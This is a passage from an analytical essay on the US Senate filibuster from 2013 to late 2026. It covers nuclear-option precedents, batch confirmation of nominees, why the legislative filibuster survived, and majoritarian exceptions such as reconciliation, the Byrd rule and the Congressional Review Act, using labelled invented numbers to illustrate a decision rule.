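The 2013 vote gave McConnell a procedure and a precedent, which made the 2017 change easier to carry out and defend, but the Republicans may not have needed it. Bill Frist's 2005 plan would already have covered Supreme Court nominees. Democrats were also prepared to change the rule. In October 2016 Tim Kaine, their candidate for vice president, said that a Democratic majority would do so if Republicans blocked a nominee to the Court. Whichever party won that election, the Senate majority would probably have abolished the Supreme Court filibuster soon after a minority used it to block a nominee.

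If Reid had left the rule alone, the Democrats could have blocked much of Trump's cabinet in early 2017, as well as Gorsuch. Several cabinet members received fewer than 60 votes, and the education secretary, Betsy DeVos, needed the vice president to break a tie. Even if the Democrats had chosen their targets carefully, B would have been at least as high as it was, and the Republicans would have had at least as much to gain from the nuclear option.

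The 2013 vote may have done more to reduce dissent within the majority. Seven Republicans had stopped Frist in 2005. In 2017 all 52 Republicans voted to overturn the ruling, including Susan Collins, Lindsey Graham and John McCain, who had signed the 2005 agreement. Some may have thought there was little restraint left to protect. But the refusal to consider Garland had also damaged trust, and it is more directly relevant to what the Democrats did. In 2006 many Democrats who opposed Samuel Alito still voted to end debate on him. In 2017, 44 of the 48 members of their caucus voted against ending debate on Gorsuch. The 2013 vote probably made the 2017 change happen sooner and more easily, but it was not essential.

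### From 30 hours to two

The link between 2013 and the later changes is stronger. Minorities of both parties increasingly used the power to delay that the new threshold had left them. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration of Nominations En Bloc* (2025) reports that the vast majority of nominees needed no recorded vote before the 2013 change, because no senator objected to them, but that this was true of only 37 per cent in 2023–24. In the decision rule, this delay was R, the cost of retaliation, and a majority could reduce it only by changing the procedure again.

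In 2019 Republicans first proposed a formal change to shorten debate after cloture, similar to the temporary order of January 2013, but could not get 60 votes for it. On 3 April they used the nuclear option to cut the limit from 30 hours to two for district judges and most executive nominees. Collins and Mike Lee were the only Republicans to vote against it. The 30-hour limit still applied to nominees to the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and 21 of the most senior executive posts.

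This reduced the maximum debate after cloture for ten district judges from 300 hours to 20. But each nominee still needed a vote on cloture and another on confirmation, so a minority that always refused unanimous consent could still take up the Senate's floor time.

### Forty-eight nominees at once

In 2025 the Democrats did that. On 8 September, a Republican complained in a speech (Congressional Record, 2025) that the Senate had confirmed no civilian nominees by unanimous consent or voice vote in Trump's first eight months back in office. That day John Thune, the majority leader, introduced a resolution to let the Senate take up 48 nominees together, or en bloc, without unanimous consent.

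He had to lower the cloture threshold twice, once for the resolution and once for the group of nominees. The Congressional Research Service gives most of the votes in the table, and News From The States' *Big batch Trump nominees moves through US Senate after Republicans change rules* reports the final one.

| September 2025 | Question before the Senate | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 9th | Reject Schumer's objection that the resolution was legislative business | 53–46 |
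| 11th | End debate on the resolution, with 60 needed | 52–47, failed |
| 11th | Uphold the ruling that this needed 60 | 45–53, overturned |
| 15th | Adopt the resolution | 51–44 |
| 17th | End debate on the 48 nominees, with 60 needed | 51–48, failed |
| 17th | Uphold the ruling that this needed 60 | 47–52, overturned |
| 18th | Confirm the 48 nominees | 51–47 |

The precedent excludes the 21 senior posts and nearly all federal judges, but it doesn't limit the size of a group. Confirming 48 nominees one at a time could take 96 votes, while confirming a group of any size usually takes four, though the process may last ten days or more. The Senate confirmed 107 more nominees on 7 October, 97 in December, 49 in May 2026 and 74 on 7 August, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate confirms FEMA chief, clears more than 70 other Trump nominees* (2026). That brings the total to 375 in less than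 a year.

Republicans said they were restoring the old practice of confirming routine nominees in batches. The Senate Republican Leader's office, in *Senate Republicans Clear the Nominations Backlog* (2025), calculated that the Senate had confirmed 90 per cent of civilian nominees without a recorded vote in Obama's first term, 65 per cent in Trump's first term and 57 per cent under Biden. One Republican argued in the Congressional Record that refusing consent on everything was itself the nuclear option, "and we have to react to it". Republicans also pointed out that two members of the Democratic caucus, Amy Klobuchar and Angus King, had proposed group confirmations in 2023.

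Schumer answered that Trump had broken norms first by choosing unqualified and sometimes dishonest nominees, and that the change would let the Senate "rubber-stamp" them. When a Republican offered the Klobuchar–King proposal on 9 September, the Democrat Alex Padilla blocked it for much the same reason, according to the Senate Republican Leader's office (2025). The parties also discussed grouping up to 15 nominees together, with shorter debates. Brian Schatz, a Democrat, said they had been "achingly close to a deal", according to PBS's *Senate GOP poised to change rules to speed up Trump's nominee confirmations*.

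The Republicans had a good case for a faster procedure. Objecting to every nominee gives little information about any particular one, and Democrats had voted for some of those they delayed. The Republicans' case for groups of unlimited size was weaker. The 2023 proposal allowed at most ten nominees per group, all from the same committee. In a group of 107, a senator cannot vote against one person without voting against the other 106. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the October group had 108 names until the Senate removed Hung Cao, the nominee for Navy undersecretary, so that the Republican Lisa Murkowski could vote against him separately.

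Delay may now move to the committees. In early September, points of order sent 33 nominations back because committees had approved most of them by voice vote, which does not prove that a majority was present. The Congressional Research Service expects committees to take more recorded votes as a result. Some cooperation continued. On 16 July 2026 the Senate confirmed five civilian nominees by voice vote, the first confirmed that way in Trump's second term, according to *Senate Republicans Begin to Process Fifth En Bloc Batch of Trump Nominations* (2026), from the Senate Republican Leader's office.

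Each of these changes reduced delay that the previous one had left in place, and the majority gained less each time, as the repeated-game account predicts. PBS's *How Republicans are trying to change Senate rules* describes the 2025 change as less significant than some earlier ones. But the majority also risked less by making it easier for either party to confirm an assistant secretary than by making it easier to confirm a Supreme Court justice. Falling trust is therefore only one possible explanation for why the majority changed the rules for smaller gains.

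### Do both parties play equally hard?

Joseph Fishkin and David Pozen, in *Asymmetric Constitutional Hardball* (2018), argue that Republicans have been more willing than Democrats to play constitutional hardball since the 1990s. They say this is partly because Democrats lose more when government stops working, since they rely on it to run the programmes their supporters value. They also argue that Republicans face stronger pressure from activists and donors not to compromise. In a reply the same year, David Bernstein agrees that hardball is common but denies that Republicans play more of it, citing the Obama administration's use of executive power.

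Obama tested the limits of that power over nominations. In January 2012 he appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board without the Senate's consent, claiming that the Senate was in recess although it was holding brief sessions every few days. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled the appointments invalid in 2014. They strictly fall outside Tushnet's definition, which covers only moves within the law, but they showed little restraint.

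Republicans made three of the four changes to cloture on nominations since 2013. That supports Fishkin and Pozen's view, but it counts only what majorities did. Democrats filibustered Bush's judges in 2003, which Tushnet used as an example of hardball, and they refused consent for nearly all nominees in 2025. Republicans obstructed Obama's nominees in between. If obstruction by minorities counts too, the record on nominations is closer to Bernstein's view. The blocking of Garland's nomination is the best evidence for Fishkin and Pozen's view, because Democrats have not done the same to a Republican president's Supreme Court nominee.

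Schumer told the Associated Press in November 2026 that his incoming majority would not allow "a right-winger" on the Supreme Court, but he would not say whether he would hold a vacancy open until after the next presidential election, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans rammed through Supreme Court nominees*. *Democratic-controlled Senate would confirm 'very few' Trump nominees* (Everett, 2026) reports that a Democratic Senate would also confirm "very few" of Trump's other nominees. The 2025 precedent will then help Trump as little as majority cloture helped Obama after Republicans took the Senate in 2015.

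### Sixty-one signatures

Ending the filibuster on nominations did not lead the Senate to end it on legislation next. On 7 April 2017, the day the Senate confirmed Gorsuch, 61 senators set aside their "past disagreements" about nominations and signed a letter asking the two leaders to oppose any limit on debate over bills. *Senators Collins, Coons Lead Effort to Preserve 60 Vote Threshold for Legislation*, from Senator Susan Collins's office, lists 29 Republicans, 31 Democrats and one independent as signers.

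All 29 Republicans who signed had voted the day before to end the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees. They were giving up a real opportunity, because their party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, and Trump wanted the 60-vote threshold gone. Only 23 Republicans had not signed, so McConnell could not have abolished the threshold even if he had wanted to.

The Democratic signatures are weaker evidence of restraint, because the filibuster was protecting the signers at the time. In January 2022, when their party had the majority, 25 of the 26 still in the Senate, all but Joe Manchin, voted to weaken it for a voting rights bill. Mazie Hirono explained to Fox News that "reality changed". It was therefore risky for the Republicans to expect restraint in return, although they could not have known in 2017 how most of the Democratic signers would vote.

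Home-state senators can still use the blue slip to block trial judges, though in Trump's first term Republicans stopped treating it as binding for appeals courts. *Trump's judge appointment blitz faces Republican resistance* (2026) reports that the White House still generally honours the custom. Honouring it requires less trust between the parties because it immediately benefits senators in the majority as well as those in the minority.

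The 2017 letter also shows that senators could treat nominations and legislation separately. Thune signed it, and eight years later he led the change that let the Senate confirm nominees in groups. Democrats accused him of using the nuclear option twice more in 2025, over California's vehicle emissions waivers and the baseline for a budget bill. But the filibuster on legislation was still intact in August 2026, according to Roll Call's *The not so secret filibuster society* (2026).

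## Why has the filibuster on legislation survived?

Two attempts to end or suspend the 60-vote threshold for bills have failed since the 2017 letter, both because senators in the majority refused to support them. Democrats tried to set the threshold aside for a voting rights bill in January 2022. President Trump spent much of 2025 and 2026 demanding that Republicans abolish it, above all to pass a voting bill that Democrats detested. In both cases one party held the House, the Senate and the presidency, so the filibuster was the main obstacle to its agenda, and B in the rule B > L + R should have been high.

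### An exception for one bill

The Freedom to Vote: John R. Lewis Act would have set national standards for early and postal voting, limited partisan gerrymandering, and restored federal review of voting changes in places with a history of discrimination. The House had passed it and President Biden wanted to sign it. All 50 members of the Democratic caucus supported it, including Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona and Joe Manchin, who had helped to negotiate much of it. All 50 Republicans opposed it and defeated cloture on 19 January 2022.

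Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, proposed an exception for this bill alone. Each senator could speak on it at most twice before the Senate voted on passage by simple majority. Opponents could have delayed the bill by talking but could not have stopped it. Schumer used much the same method as Harry Reid in 2013, but this time the Senate upheld the chair's ruling by 52 to 48. Manchin and Sinema voted with the Republicans. Schumer needed both of them to reach 50 votes, which would have allowed Vice President Kamala Harris to break the tie.

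Manchin objected to changing the rules by simple majority, as he had in 2013, and argued that the filibuster gives small states like West Virginia a say. Sinema said that ending the threshold would deepen the country's divisions and let each new majority reverse the last one's laws. In a *Washington Post* article in June 2021, she had asked reformers to imagine a later majority replacing their voting law with a national voter ID requirement. Less than five years later, Republicans proposed such a requirement, and Democrats used the filibuster to block it. The Republican majority had still not abolished the filibuster by early December 2026, although the president had been demanding it for more than a year and Sinema's colleagues might have predicted in 2022 that Republicans would do so.

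### Trump's demand

Trump pressed Republican senators to end the filibuster during the government shutdown of autumn 2025, when Democrats were refusing to pass a funding bill without an extension of health insurance subsidies. At a breakfast on 5 November, the 36th day, he told the senators to do it that afternoon. Mason, Slattery and Morgan (2025), in *Senate Republicans brush off Trump's push to end filibuster*, reported that far more of them than were needed to stop the change said afterwards that they would keep the rule. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin disagreed. He expected Democrats to abolish it as soon as they had a majority, "so we better beat them to the punch". The shutdown ended a week later, after eight members of the Democratic caucus gave way and voted for a funding bill, which removed the most urgent reason for abolishing the filibuster.

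The SAVE America Act revived the argument over the filibuster. The House passed it by 218 to 213 in February 2026, the same month that funding for the Department of Homeland Security lapsed. On 22 March Trump linked the two disputes. KIOS quotes his instruction to make no deal with Democrats until they voted for the act, and to "Kill the Filibuster". John Thune, the majority leader, gave the bill floor time but never held a vote on the filibuster rule. Mike Lee of Utah wanted to make opponents hold the floor until they gave up, but Thune told Fox News that even this would take 51 votes, and that he did not have them.

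After more than a month of debate on the SAVE America Act, the Senate moved on to immigration funding. The Washington Examiner's *Even some supporters say the SAVE America Act is dead in Senate* (2026) reported at the end of April that Thune had not committed to returning to the bill. By then, Republicans had tried to add its main provisions to their budget plan, but Republican senators Susan Collins, Lisa Murkowski, Mitch McConnell and Thom Tillis had voted with the Democrats to block the attempt. Rivas's *Senate rejects yet another GOP push to revive SAVE America Act* reported that the same four helped defeat another such amendment in June, by 50 to 48.

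That vote suggests the filibuster may not have been the only obstacle. If all 53 Republicans had been present and the four had still opposed the amendment, it would have had 49 supporters, one short of the 50 the party needed even with the vice president's vote. A senator might support the bill but object to putting it in a budget package. But if the four opposed the bill itself, it would have failed even without the filibuster, and so the measure Trump wanted most added nothing to B.

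In early August Lee and several allies refused to let the Senate leave for the summer without passing the act. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Senators head for the exits without meeting Trump's demands for voting bill* (2026), they gave way after a nearly 20-hour session, a long party meeting and a phone call with Trump, who agreed to try the budget route again in September. A slimmer bill that only required voters to show identification had failed that day, largely on party lines. Lee conceded that Republicans did not have "the wherewithal to pass it".

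Thune's count is credible because senators who wanted the opposite result agreed with it. His critics object that he never tested it with a vote. But Johnson, who favoured abolition, told the Washington Examiner it was "not his fault that we don't have the votes". Kevin Cramer, a Republican who wants to keep the filibuster, said that "25 or 30" other Republicans opposed abolition but would not say so aloud, Roll Call reports. Cramer has an interest in giving a high estimate, but even a fifth of that number, five or six senators, would have been enough, since four Republican dissenters could block abolition.

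### The majority changes hands

Democrats won the Senate on 3 November 2026, gaining nine seats. Republicans still held both chambers and the presidency until January, and some wanted to pass bills before then. Rick Scott of Florida wrote five days after the election that his party had two months to pass the SAVE America Act, according to Freedom Bunker's *Voter ID Laws Win Big In Midterms Despite Blue Wave* (2026). On 1 December Lee argued that if Democrats were going to abolish the filibuster in January, Republicans should do it now and pass their bills first.

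Thune replied that Democrats might someday "try and steal the car", but Republicans would not hand them the keys (Twitchy, *John Thune Pleads With Democrats Not to Nuke the Filibuster*, 2026). He wanted Democrats to bear the blame if they ended the rule, and he hoped some of them would refuse. He had been more direct in a November interview quoted by AMAC, when he defended the filibuster as a voice for the minority and added, "We are going to be that minority."

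On 1 December, Senate Democrats chose Schumer over Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, by 38 votes to 12, to lead their new majority (ABC News, *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen*, 2026). When a reporter asked him about the filibuster afterwards, he said Senate Democrats would soon begin discussing it "at great length". Shutt and Figueroa, in *Schumer Defeats Van Hollen In Closed-Door Vote For US Senate Majority Leader*, took him to mean debates over whether to change the rule or possibly eliminate it.

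Some conservative commentators treated this as a plan to abolish the filibuster, but he did not go nearly that far. The New Republic's *The Bar for Chuck Schumer Was Just Raised* noted that he had made no pledge but had not quite dodged the question. Stella (2026), in *Schumer evades question on ending filibuster after being elected Democratic Senate leader*, called the answer a deflection and noted that he has consistently refused to take a public position. Even so, promising a discussion is a small change. Van Hollen told an interviewer that evening that the whole caucus had never had one, according to Truthout's *Van Hollen Says Democrats Must Pursue Filibuster Reform to Raise Minimum Wage*.

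Van Hollen calls the filibuster anti-democratic and wants it gone, but the leadership vote was not a vote on the rule. He left the timing to the caucus, and in a letter to colleagues he proposed first looking for four Republican votes on each bill and deciding how much obstruction would justify a change (Mesa). Other Democrats disagree about the rule. *As US Democrats look to next era* (Anews, 2026) reports that Elizabeth Warren would bring anti-corruption bills to the floor and remove the filibuster if Republicans blocked them. James Talarico, the new senator from Texas, calls the rule a relic of segregation, while John Fetterman of Pennsylvania now defends it. Andy Kim of New Jersey told Fox News that changing it could be "a double-edged sword" and wants to try other routes first.

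Schumer would need 51 votes to set a new precedent, because a Republican vice president would break a tie. He has 56 members, so he could lose five. Greene (2026), in *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*, quotes Gregory Wawro's warning that not everybody with a "D" after their name will vote in lockstep. At the start of December, the 60-vote threshold was in force, and neither party had scheduled a vote to end it.

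### What a veto does to the gain

Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes 67 Senate votes, more than the 60 needed for cloture, so abolishing the filibuster would not help Democrats pass anything over Trump's objection. It would help only with bills that Trump would sign but at least 41 senators would block.

Without the filibuster, Democrats might be able to pass a few bills that Trump would sign but most Republican senators dislike. Trump said on 1 December that he saw room for agreement on health care, and Schumer could make a deal with him on that. Abolition would also give the Democrats more leverage over government funding. They could send Trump a bill written without Republican senators and make him choose between signing it and shutting down the government. With the filibuster, 41 Republicans can keep such a bill from reaching him. But most of the Democratic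 programme would still not become law.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the blocked bills would be worth 20 to the deciding Democrat if they all became law, that Trump would sign a tenth of them by value, and that her expected losses from abolition, L + R, are 9.

| Invented case | Value of blocked bills | Share the president would sign | B | L + R | Filibuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, Trump in office | 20 | 10% | 2 | 9 | Survives |
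| 2029, a Democrat in office | 20 | 100% | 20 | 9 | Falls |

If she waits until January 2029, she will also know which party has the presidency and the Senate. If she abolishes the filibuster in 2027 and the Republicans win the presidency and both chambers in 2028, they can pass whatever 51 of their senators agree on, without having to end the filibuster themselves. By waiting, she gives up laws worth 2 but can still choose later whether to abolish it.

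Some Democrats think Trump's vetoes would be useful, because voters would see him rejecting popular bills. Indivisible, a progressive campaign group, wants the filibuster abolished on the first day. Bill Shipley, a former prosecutor quoted by RedState (2026), instead expects Democrats to keep it and spend two years blaming Republican senators for blocking their bills. Either strategy would give Democrats a campaign issue for 2028, but only abolition would hurt them if the Republicans win. Mesa also expects no decision before that election.

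The veto also helps the Republicans, which makes their restraint after the election harder to explain. If they had abolished the filibuster in November, Trump could still have vetoed Democratic bills for two years, so their losses would have begun only in 2029, and only if a Democrat became president. If they were sure that the Democrats would then abolish the filibuster anyway, L was close to zero. Lee's argument was sound if one accepts that premise. Thune's answer makes more sense if he saw a fair chance that enough Democrats would refuse, as two had in 2022.

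### Fear of the next majority

Senators most often defend the filibuster by saying they will need it when they lose the majority. John Curtis of Utah wrote in July 2026 that if Republicans ended it, their agenda would face "guaranteed death come the next majority". Fetterman, who campaigned in 2022 to abolish it, changed his mind after Trump's return, when Democrats were in the minority.

Fear of losing the Senate explains the Republicans' choice in 2025 and 2026 fairly well, but it explains the Democrats' vote in 2022 less well. The Republicans had 53 seats and a difficult election ahead, and most of them decided that one voting bill was not worth the risk. The Democrats had no seats to spare and an election ten months away, but 48 of the 50 voted for the exception. Manchin and Sinema, who voted against it, faced the same chance of losing the Senate as their colleagues. As two of the most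 conservative members of the caucus, they probably had less to lose from Republican laws, so if fear alone decided the matter, they should have been among the easiest to persuade.

### Hiding behind the rule

Some senators may praise a bill in public, dislike it in private, and rely on the 60-vote threshold to kill it. The Washington Examiner reported that Thune's handling of the SAVE America Act spared vulnerable members a difficult vote, and Johnson thought this was "by design". But that vote would have combined two questions, whether to change the filibuster and whether to pass the bill. By Cramer's account, his silent colleagues were hiding their support for the filibuster from a president who wanted it gone, which is different from using the filibuster to hide opposition to a bill.

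The vote on the June amendment doesn't settle the matter either. The amendment needed 60 votes because it faced a procedural objection, so Republicans could vote for it knowing that it would fail. The four who voted no were willing to oppose it in public, and two of them, McConnell and Tillis, were retiring. The roll call doesn't show whether any of the 48 who voted yes were relieved that it failed.

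A better example is the vote Bernie Sanders forced in 2021 on adding a $15 minimum wage to a bill that Republicans could not filibuster. Truthout notes that conservative Democrats helped defeat the increase. Their party's leaders had long called for a higher wage, but the filibuster usually kept Democratic senators from having to say whether they agreed. Several senators joining the Democratic caucus in January come from Republican-leaning states, so they may also value that protection.

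Sheltering does not fit the vote of January 2022 very well, because Manchin and Sinema supported the bill and the proposed filibuster exception covered only that bill. They could still have worried that the exception would spread to bills they opposed. That worry would have been reasonable, since the Senate's decision to keep the filibuster for Supreme Court nominees lasted less than four years. But their votes in January 2022 cannot show whether this was their motive.

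### Attachment to the Senate

Nearly every defender of the filibuster claims to be protecting the Senate as an institution. One test of that claim is whether senators kept the same position in the majority and in the minority, especially when it worked against their interests, and many did not. KIOS quotes Schumer in 2005 warning that Republicans who changed the rules in mid-stream would turn the country into a "banana republic", but in 2022 he tried to change them himself. Lee signed the 2017 letter and now leads the campaign for abolition. John Cornyn of Texas came out for abolition in March 2026, during a primary in which Trump backed his opponent. He lost, and in July he shared, without comment, Curtis's article defending the filibuster.

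Manchin passes this test. He opposed the nuclear option in 2013, when his party had the majority; signed the letter in 2017, when it was in the minority; and voted against the exception in 2022, when a bill he had worked on depended on it. Sinema's record is shorter because she reached the Senate only in 2019, but the Arizona Democratic Party censured her within days of the 2022 vote. Neither senator seems to have gained anything from that vote that week. The filibuster does benefit some moderates in the way the Krehbiels describe, by forcing their own leader to compromise, and that probably mattered to both senators on economic bills. But the Republicans were not offering a compromise on voting rights, so the filibuster gave Manchin and Sinema nothing in return for blocking a bill they wanted.

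Fear therefore best explains why most of the Republicans who kept the rule in 2025 and 2026 did so, while attachment to the rule best explains why two Democrats saved it in 2022. The filibuster can survive without a majority agreeing on a reason to keep it. The Democrats could not lose even one senator when they held 50 seats. If they hold 56, it will take six defections to stop them, which is a lot to expect because senators with Manchin's record are rare.

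If the Democrats leave the filibuster alone in 2027 and 2028, all three explanations will remain plausible, because Trump's veto is reason enough to wait. If they abolish it while he can veto nearly everything they pass, the decision rule will have failed a fair test. The explanations would lead to different predictions if a Democrat won the presidency in 2028 and the party kept the Senate. Senators who had only been afraid of losing would then have a programme to weigh against that fear. Those who had been sheltering would need another reason to vote no.

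## Which laws can pass without facing a filibuster?

Senate majorities have passed some of their most important laws of the past 45 years by simple majority, although opponents could filibuster most other bills. This is possible because Congress can limit debate by statute, and the Senate needs cloture only when a debate has no other way to end. If a law limits debate on a future measure to 20 hours, the Senate votes when the time runs out, and 41 opponents cannot stop it.

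The political scientist Molly Reynolds calls these provisions "majoritarian exceptions". In *Exceptions to the Rule* (2017), she counts 161 that Congress adopted between 1969 and 2014, on subjects from trade and arms sales to Medicare. Senators can filibuster a bill that would create an exception, so a majority may need the minority's votes to pass it. Once the exception is law, the majority can use it without those votes.

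### Budget reconciliation

The best-known exception comes from the Congressional Budget Act of 1974. The Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The House and Senate adopt a budget resolution, which sets goals for spending and revenue. It instructs certain committees to change the law by a given dollar amount, but cannot tell them which policies to choose.
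2. Those committees draft their changes, and the Budget Committee combines the drafts into one bill without altering their substance.
3. The Senate votes on taking up the bill. Senators cannot debate this motion, so opponents cannot filibuster it.
4. The Senate debates the bill for up to 20 hours, divided equally between the parties.
5. Senators can then go on offering amendments, usually with two minutes of explanation for each. The act does not limit their number, and this "vote-arama" continues until senators have no more to offer.
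6. The Senate votes on the bill, which needs a simple majority.

Early reconciliation bills attracted provisions that had little to do with the budget. In response the Senate adopted the Byrd rule, named after Robert Byrd. Under this rule, senators can object to a provision if it:

1. changes neither spending nor revenue;
2. raises spending or cuts revenue when its committee has not met its instructions;
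3. lies outside the jurisdiction of the committee that submitted it;
4. has a budget effect that is "merely incidental" to its policy effect;
5. increases the deficit in any year after the period the bill covers; or
6. changes Social Security's retirement, survivors or disability benefits.

Both parties usually argue their case to the parliamentarian before the bill reaches the floor, so that its sponsors can rewrite or drop what she advises against. If a senator objects on the floor and the presiding officer agrees, only the offending words come out of the bill.

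Keeping provisions that violate the Byrd rule in a reconciliation bill takes 60 votes, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Reconciliation Process* notes that overturning the presiding officer's ruling also takes 60. A majority of 53 therefore cannot overturn a ruling the way Harry Reid's majority overturned Patrick Leahy's in 2013. But this protects the minority only if the presiding officer follows the parliamentarian's advice. If he ignored it and ruled for the majority, the minority would need 60 votes to overturn him.

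### A tax cut that passed and a deregulation that failed

The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires people who buy a gun silencer to register it, pass a background check and, until 2026, pay a $200 tax. In 2025 House Republicans tried to use their budget bill to remove silencers from the act, and Senate Republicans added short-barreled rifles and shotguns to the proposal. The proposal would have affected the budget by reducing revenue, but the Associated Press' *Republicans hit major setback in their effort to ease regulations* (2025) reported that the parliamentarian found that it failed the "merely incidental" test. The lost tax was a minor consequence of ending the registration and the checks.

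Republicans then kept only the tax cut. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Firearms Act and P.L. 119-21* (2025) explains that the final law set the tax at $0 from January 2026 but left registration and background checks in place. The provision now directly reduced revenue, so the loss could not be considered incidental.

Gun groups and 15 states soon argued in court that the registration requirement was based on Congress's power to tax, so it lost its legal basis when the tax ended. If judges agree, a provision allowed under the Byrd rule will have led to much of the deregulation that the rule had blocked.

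### What majorities have used it for

Congress considered 29 reconciliation bills between 1980 and 2025. It enacted 24, and presidents vetoed four. The other, a Republican attempt in 2017 to repeal much of President Obama's health care law, failed in the Senate after an amendment lost by 49 to 51. Reconciliation removes the need for 60 votes, but the majority party still has to assemble a Senate majority from its own members.

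Republicans used budget reconciliation to pass the tax cuts of 2001, 2003, 2017 and 2025. Democrats used it for part of Obama's health care law in 2010, pandemic relief in 2021, and climate and health spending in 2022. Most of the early reconciliation bills aimed to reduce the deficit, but the laws of 2017, 2021 and 2025 increased it.

In June 2026 Republicans used reconciliation to fund immigration enforcement without the Democrats, who had been withholding the money since February. The law provided $38 billion for Immigration and Customs Enforcement, $26 billion for the Border Patrol and $5 billion for unforeseen costs, according to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill giving nearly $70B to his immigration enforcement agenda* (2026). The House passed it 214 to 212. Every Senate Republican except Lisa Murkowski voted for it, as Richman reports in *Trump signs $70B bill to fund ICE, Border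 Patrol for 3 years* (2026).

The Byrd rule removed $1 billion that Republicans had included in the package for White House security, partly for President Trump's new ballroom. The parliamentarian advised that the funding went beyond the Judiciary Committee's jurisdiction (CBS News, *Senate GOP revising White House ballroom security funding plan after parliamentarian ruling*). Republicans also failed to attach the SAVE America Act.

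But the Democrats lost their leverage. Congress normally funds these agencies one year at a time, so a minority of 41 senators can regularly demand conditions. Republicans instead provided three years of funding at once. Senators cannot bargain by withholding that money before Trump's term ends, and a bill to take it back would need his signature.

### Laws written to expire

The Byrd rule's limit on later deficits gives majorities a reason to write temporary laws. Suppose a bill covers ten years and cuts taxes by 100 a year. If nothing offsets the cut, making it permanent would add 100 to the deficit in the eleventh year and break the rule, but ending it after eight years would comply. In 2017 Republicans made the corporate rate cut permanent but let most of the cuts for individuals expire after 2025. Families and small businesses could not be sure what they would owe after that, and Congress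 had to act by the end of 2025 or let taxes rise.

In 2025 Republicans made those cuts permanent. To avoid breaking the same rule, they changed the baseline, the forecast against which Congress measures a bill's cost. Under a "current law" baseline, a temporary tax cut ends on schedule, so extending it costs 100 a year. Extending it costs nothing under a "current policy" baseline, which already includes the cut continuing.

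Republicans relied on section 312 of the Budget Act, which lets the Budget Committee's estimates determine the figures. In *More Provisions Violate Byrd Rule in Republicans' "One Big, Beautiful Bill"* (2025), Democrats on the Senate Budget Committee called this an "unprecedented abuse" of the section and noted on 27 June that the parliamentarian had not settled the question. A few days later, the Senate upheld the new baseline on a party-line vote.

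Official forecasts already assume that some expiring spending programs will continue, so Republicans could fairly say that treating taxes the same way is consistent. But they used one baseline in 2017 and the other in 2025. In the example, Congress counts a cost of 800 when it passes the eight-year tax cut and nothing when it makes the cut permanent, so it never counts the cost after the eighth year.

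### Trade deals, military bases and agency rules

Congress has used similar time limits to approve trade agreements since the 1970s. Under "fast-track" procedures, the president negotiates an agreement and sends Congress a bill to carry it out. Senators cannot amend or filibuster the bill. Other governments might be reluctant to make difficult concessions if the Senate could rewrite the deal afterwards.

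Most senators may agree that the country has too many military bases, but each wants to protect those in their own state. An independent commission therefore chooses which to close, and the Senate votes on the whole list without amendments or a filibuster.

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress cancel a federal agency's new rule by simple majority within a limited period. The president can veto the cancellation, so the act is most useful just after the White House changes parties, when the new president is glad to have the previous president's rules cancelled. Republicans used it repeatedly in early 2025 against the Biden administration's energy regulations.

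Reynolds argues that majority parties create and use these exceptions when doing so helps them keep control of the Senate. An exception can help them deliver popular policies, claim credit for them and avoid blame for unpopular ones. This general claim is hard to disprove, because almost any law a party wants could be said to help it win elections. Reynolds also makes a more testable prediction about reconciliation, that the programs a majority changes will depend on which seats it has to defend at the next election.

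### California's waivers

The Clean Air Act lets California set stricter vehicle standards than federal ones if the Environmental Protection Agency grants it a waiver. The Biden administration granted three waivers, one allowing the state to phase out sales of new gasoline-powered cars and two covering trucks. In 2025 Republicans tried to cancel all three under the Congressional Review Act. That act covers only rules, but the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, considered such a waiver an order, and the parliamentarian agreed.

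John Thune got around this on 21 May by first taking up an unrelated resolution on hydrogen fuel systems. While it was pending, the Senate voted 51 to 46 to allow points of order under the act (Roll Call, *Senate sidesteps parliamentarian, widens reach of CRA*, 2025). Thune then used one to establish that resolutions like those on the waivers were entitled to limited debate. Chuck Schumer asked for five recesses, ranging from 90 minutes to 10, and lost every vote. The next day the Senate overturned the first waiver by 51 to 44 (NOTUS, *Senate Overturns California's Electric Vehicle Mandate in Defiance of Parliamentarian*).

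Schumer told the Republicans that "this is nuclear, no ands, ifs or buts". Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat from Rhode Island, argued in the Congressional Record (2025) that Republicans were in effect amending the Congressional Review Act by overruling the parliamentarian. WBHM's *Senate overrules parliamentarian and votes to undo California EV rule* notes that the Senate had overruled its parliamentarian only a handful of times in the post's 90 years.

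Thune denied that he was weakening the filibuster and accused the Government Accountability Office (GAO) of limiting Congress's power. Murkowski said that the Environmental Protection Agency had classified the waivers as rules and the GAO had disagreed. Such a disagreement had not happened before, she said, so "there really is no precedent for the parliamentarian here".

Both 2025 disputes were over the meaning of a statute, not the text of a standing rule, so neither decision was a nuclear option in the strict sense. Both statutes were also less clear than the "three-fifths" that Reid's majority overrode in 2013. But the waiver votes had much the same effect, because Republicans decided by simple majority that a measure that would otherwise have needed 60 votes could pass with 51. If an agency can bring a decision under the Congressional Review Act by calling it a rule, a future administration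 could do the same with many of its predecessor's decisions. Schumer warned that Democrats would read the act just as broadly when they returned to power.

### Do the exceptions protect the filibuster or empty it?

The R Street Institute's *Molly Reynolds' Exceptions to the Rule*, a review of her book, argues that exceptions reduce the demand for abolishing the filibuster because they give a determined majority another way to pass laws. The decision rule B > L + R helps show when this should work. An exception lowers B because the minority can block less. It also lowers L because the other party can use the same exception when it has a majority, so keeping the filibuster would protect a senator from fewer of that party's laws. But an exception doesn't necessarily lower R, the harm from retaliation.

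| Invented case | B | L | R | L + R | Filibuster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exceptions | 11 | 6 | 3 | 9 | Falls |
| Exceptions cover half of each party's program | 5.5 | 3 | 3 | 6 | Survives |

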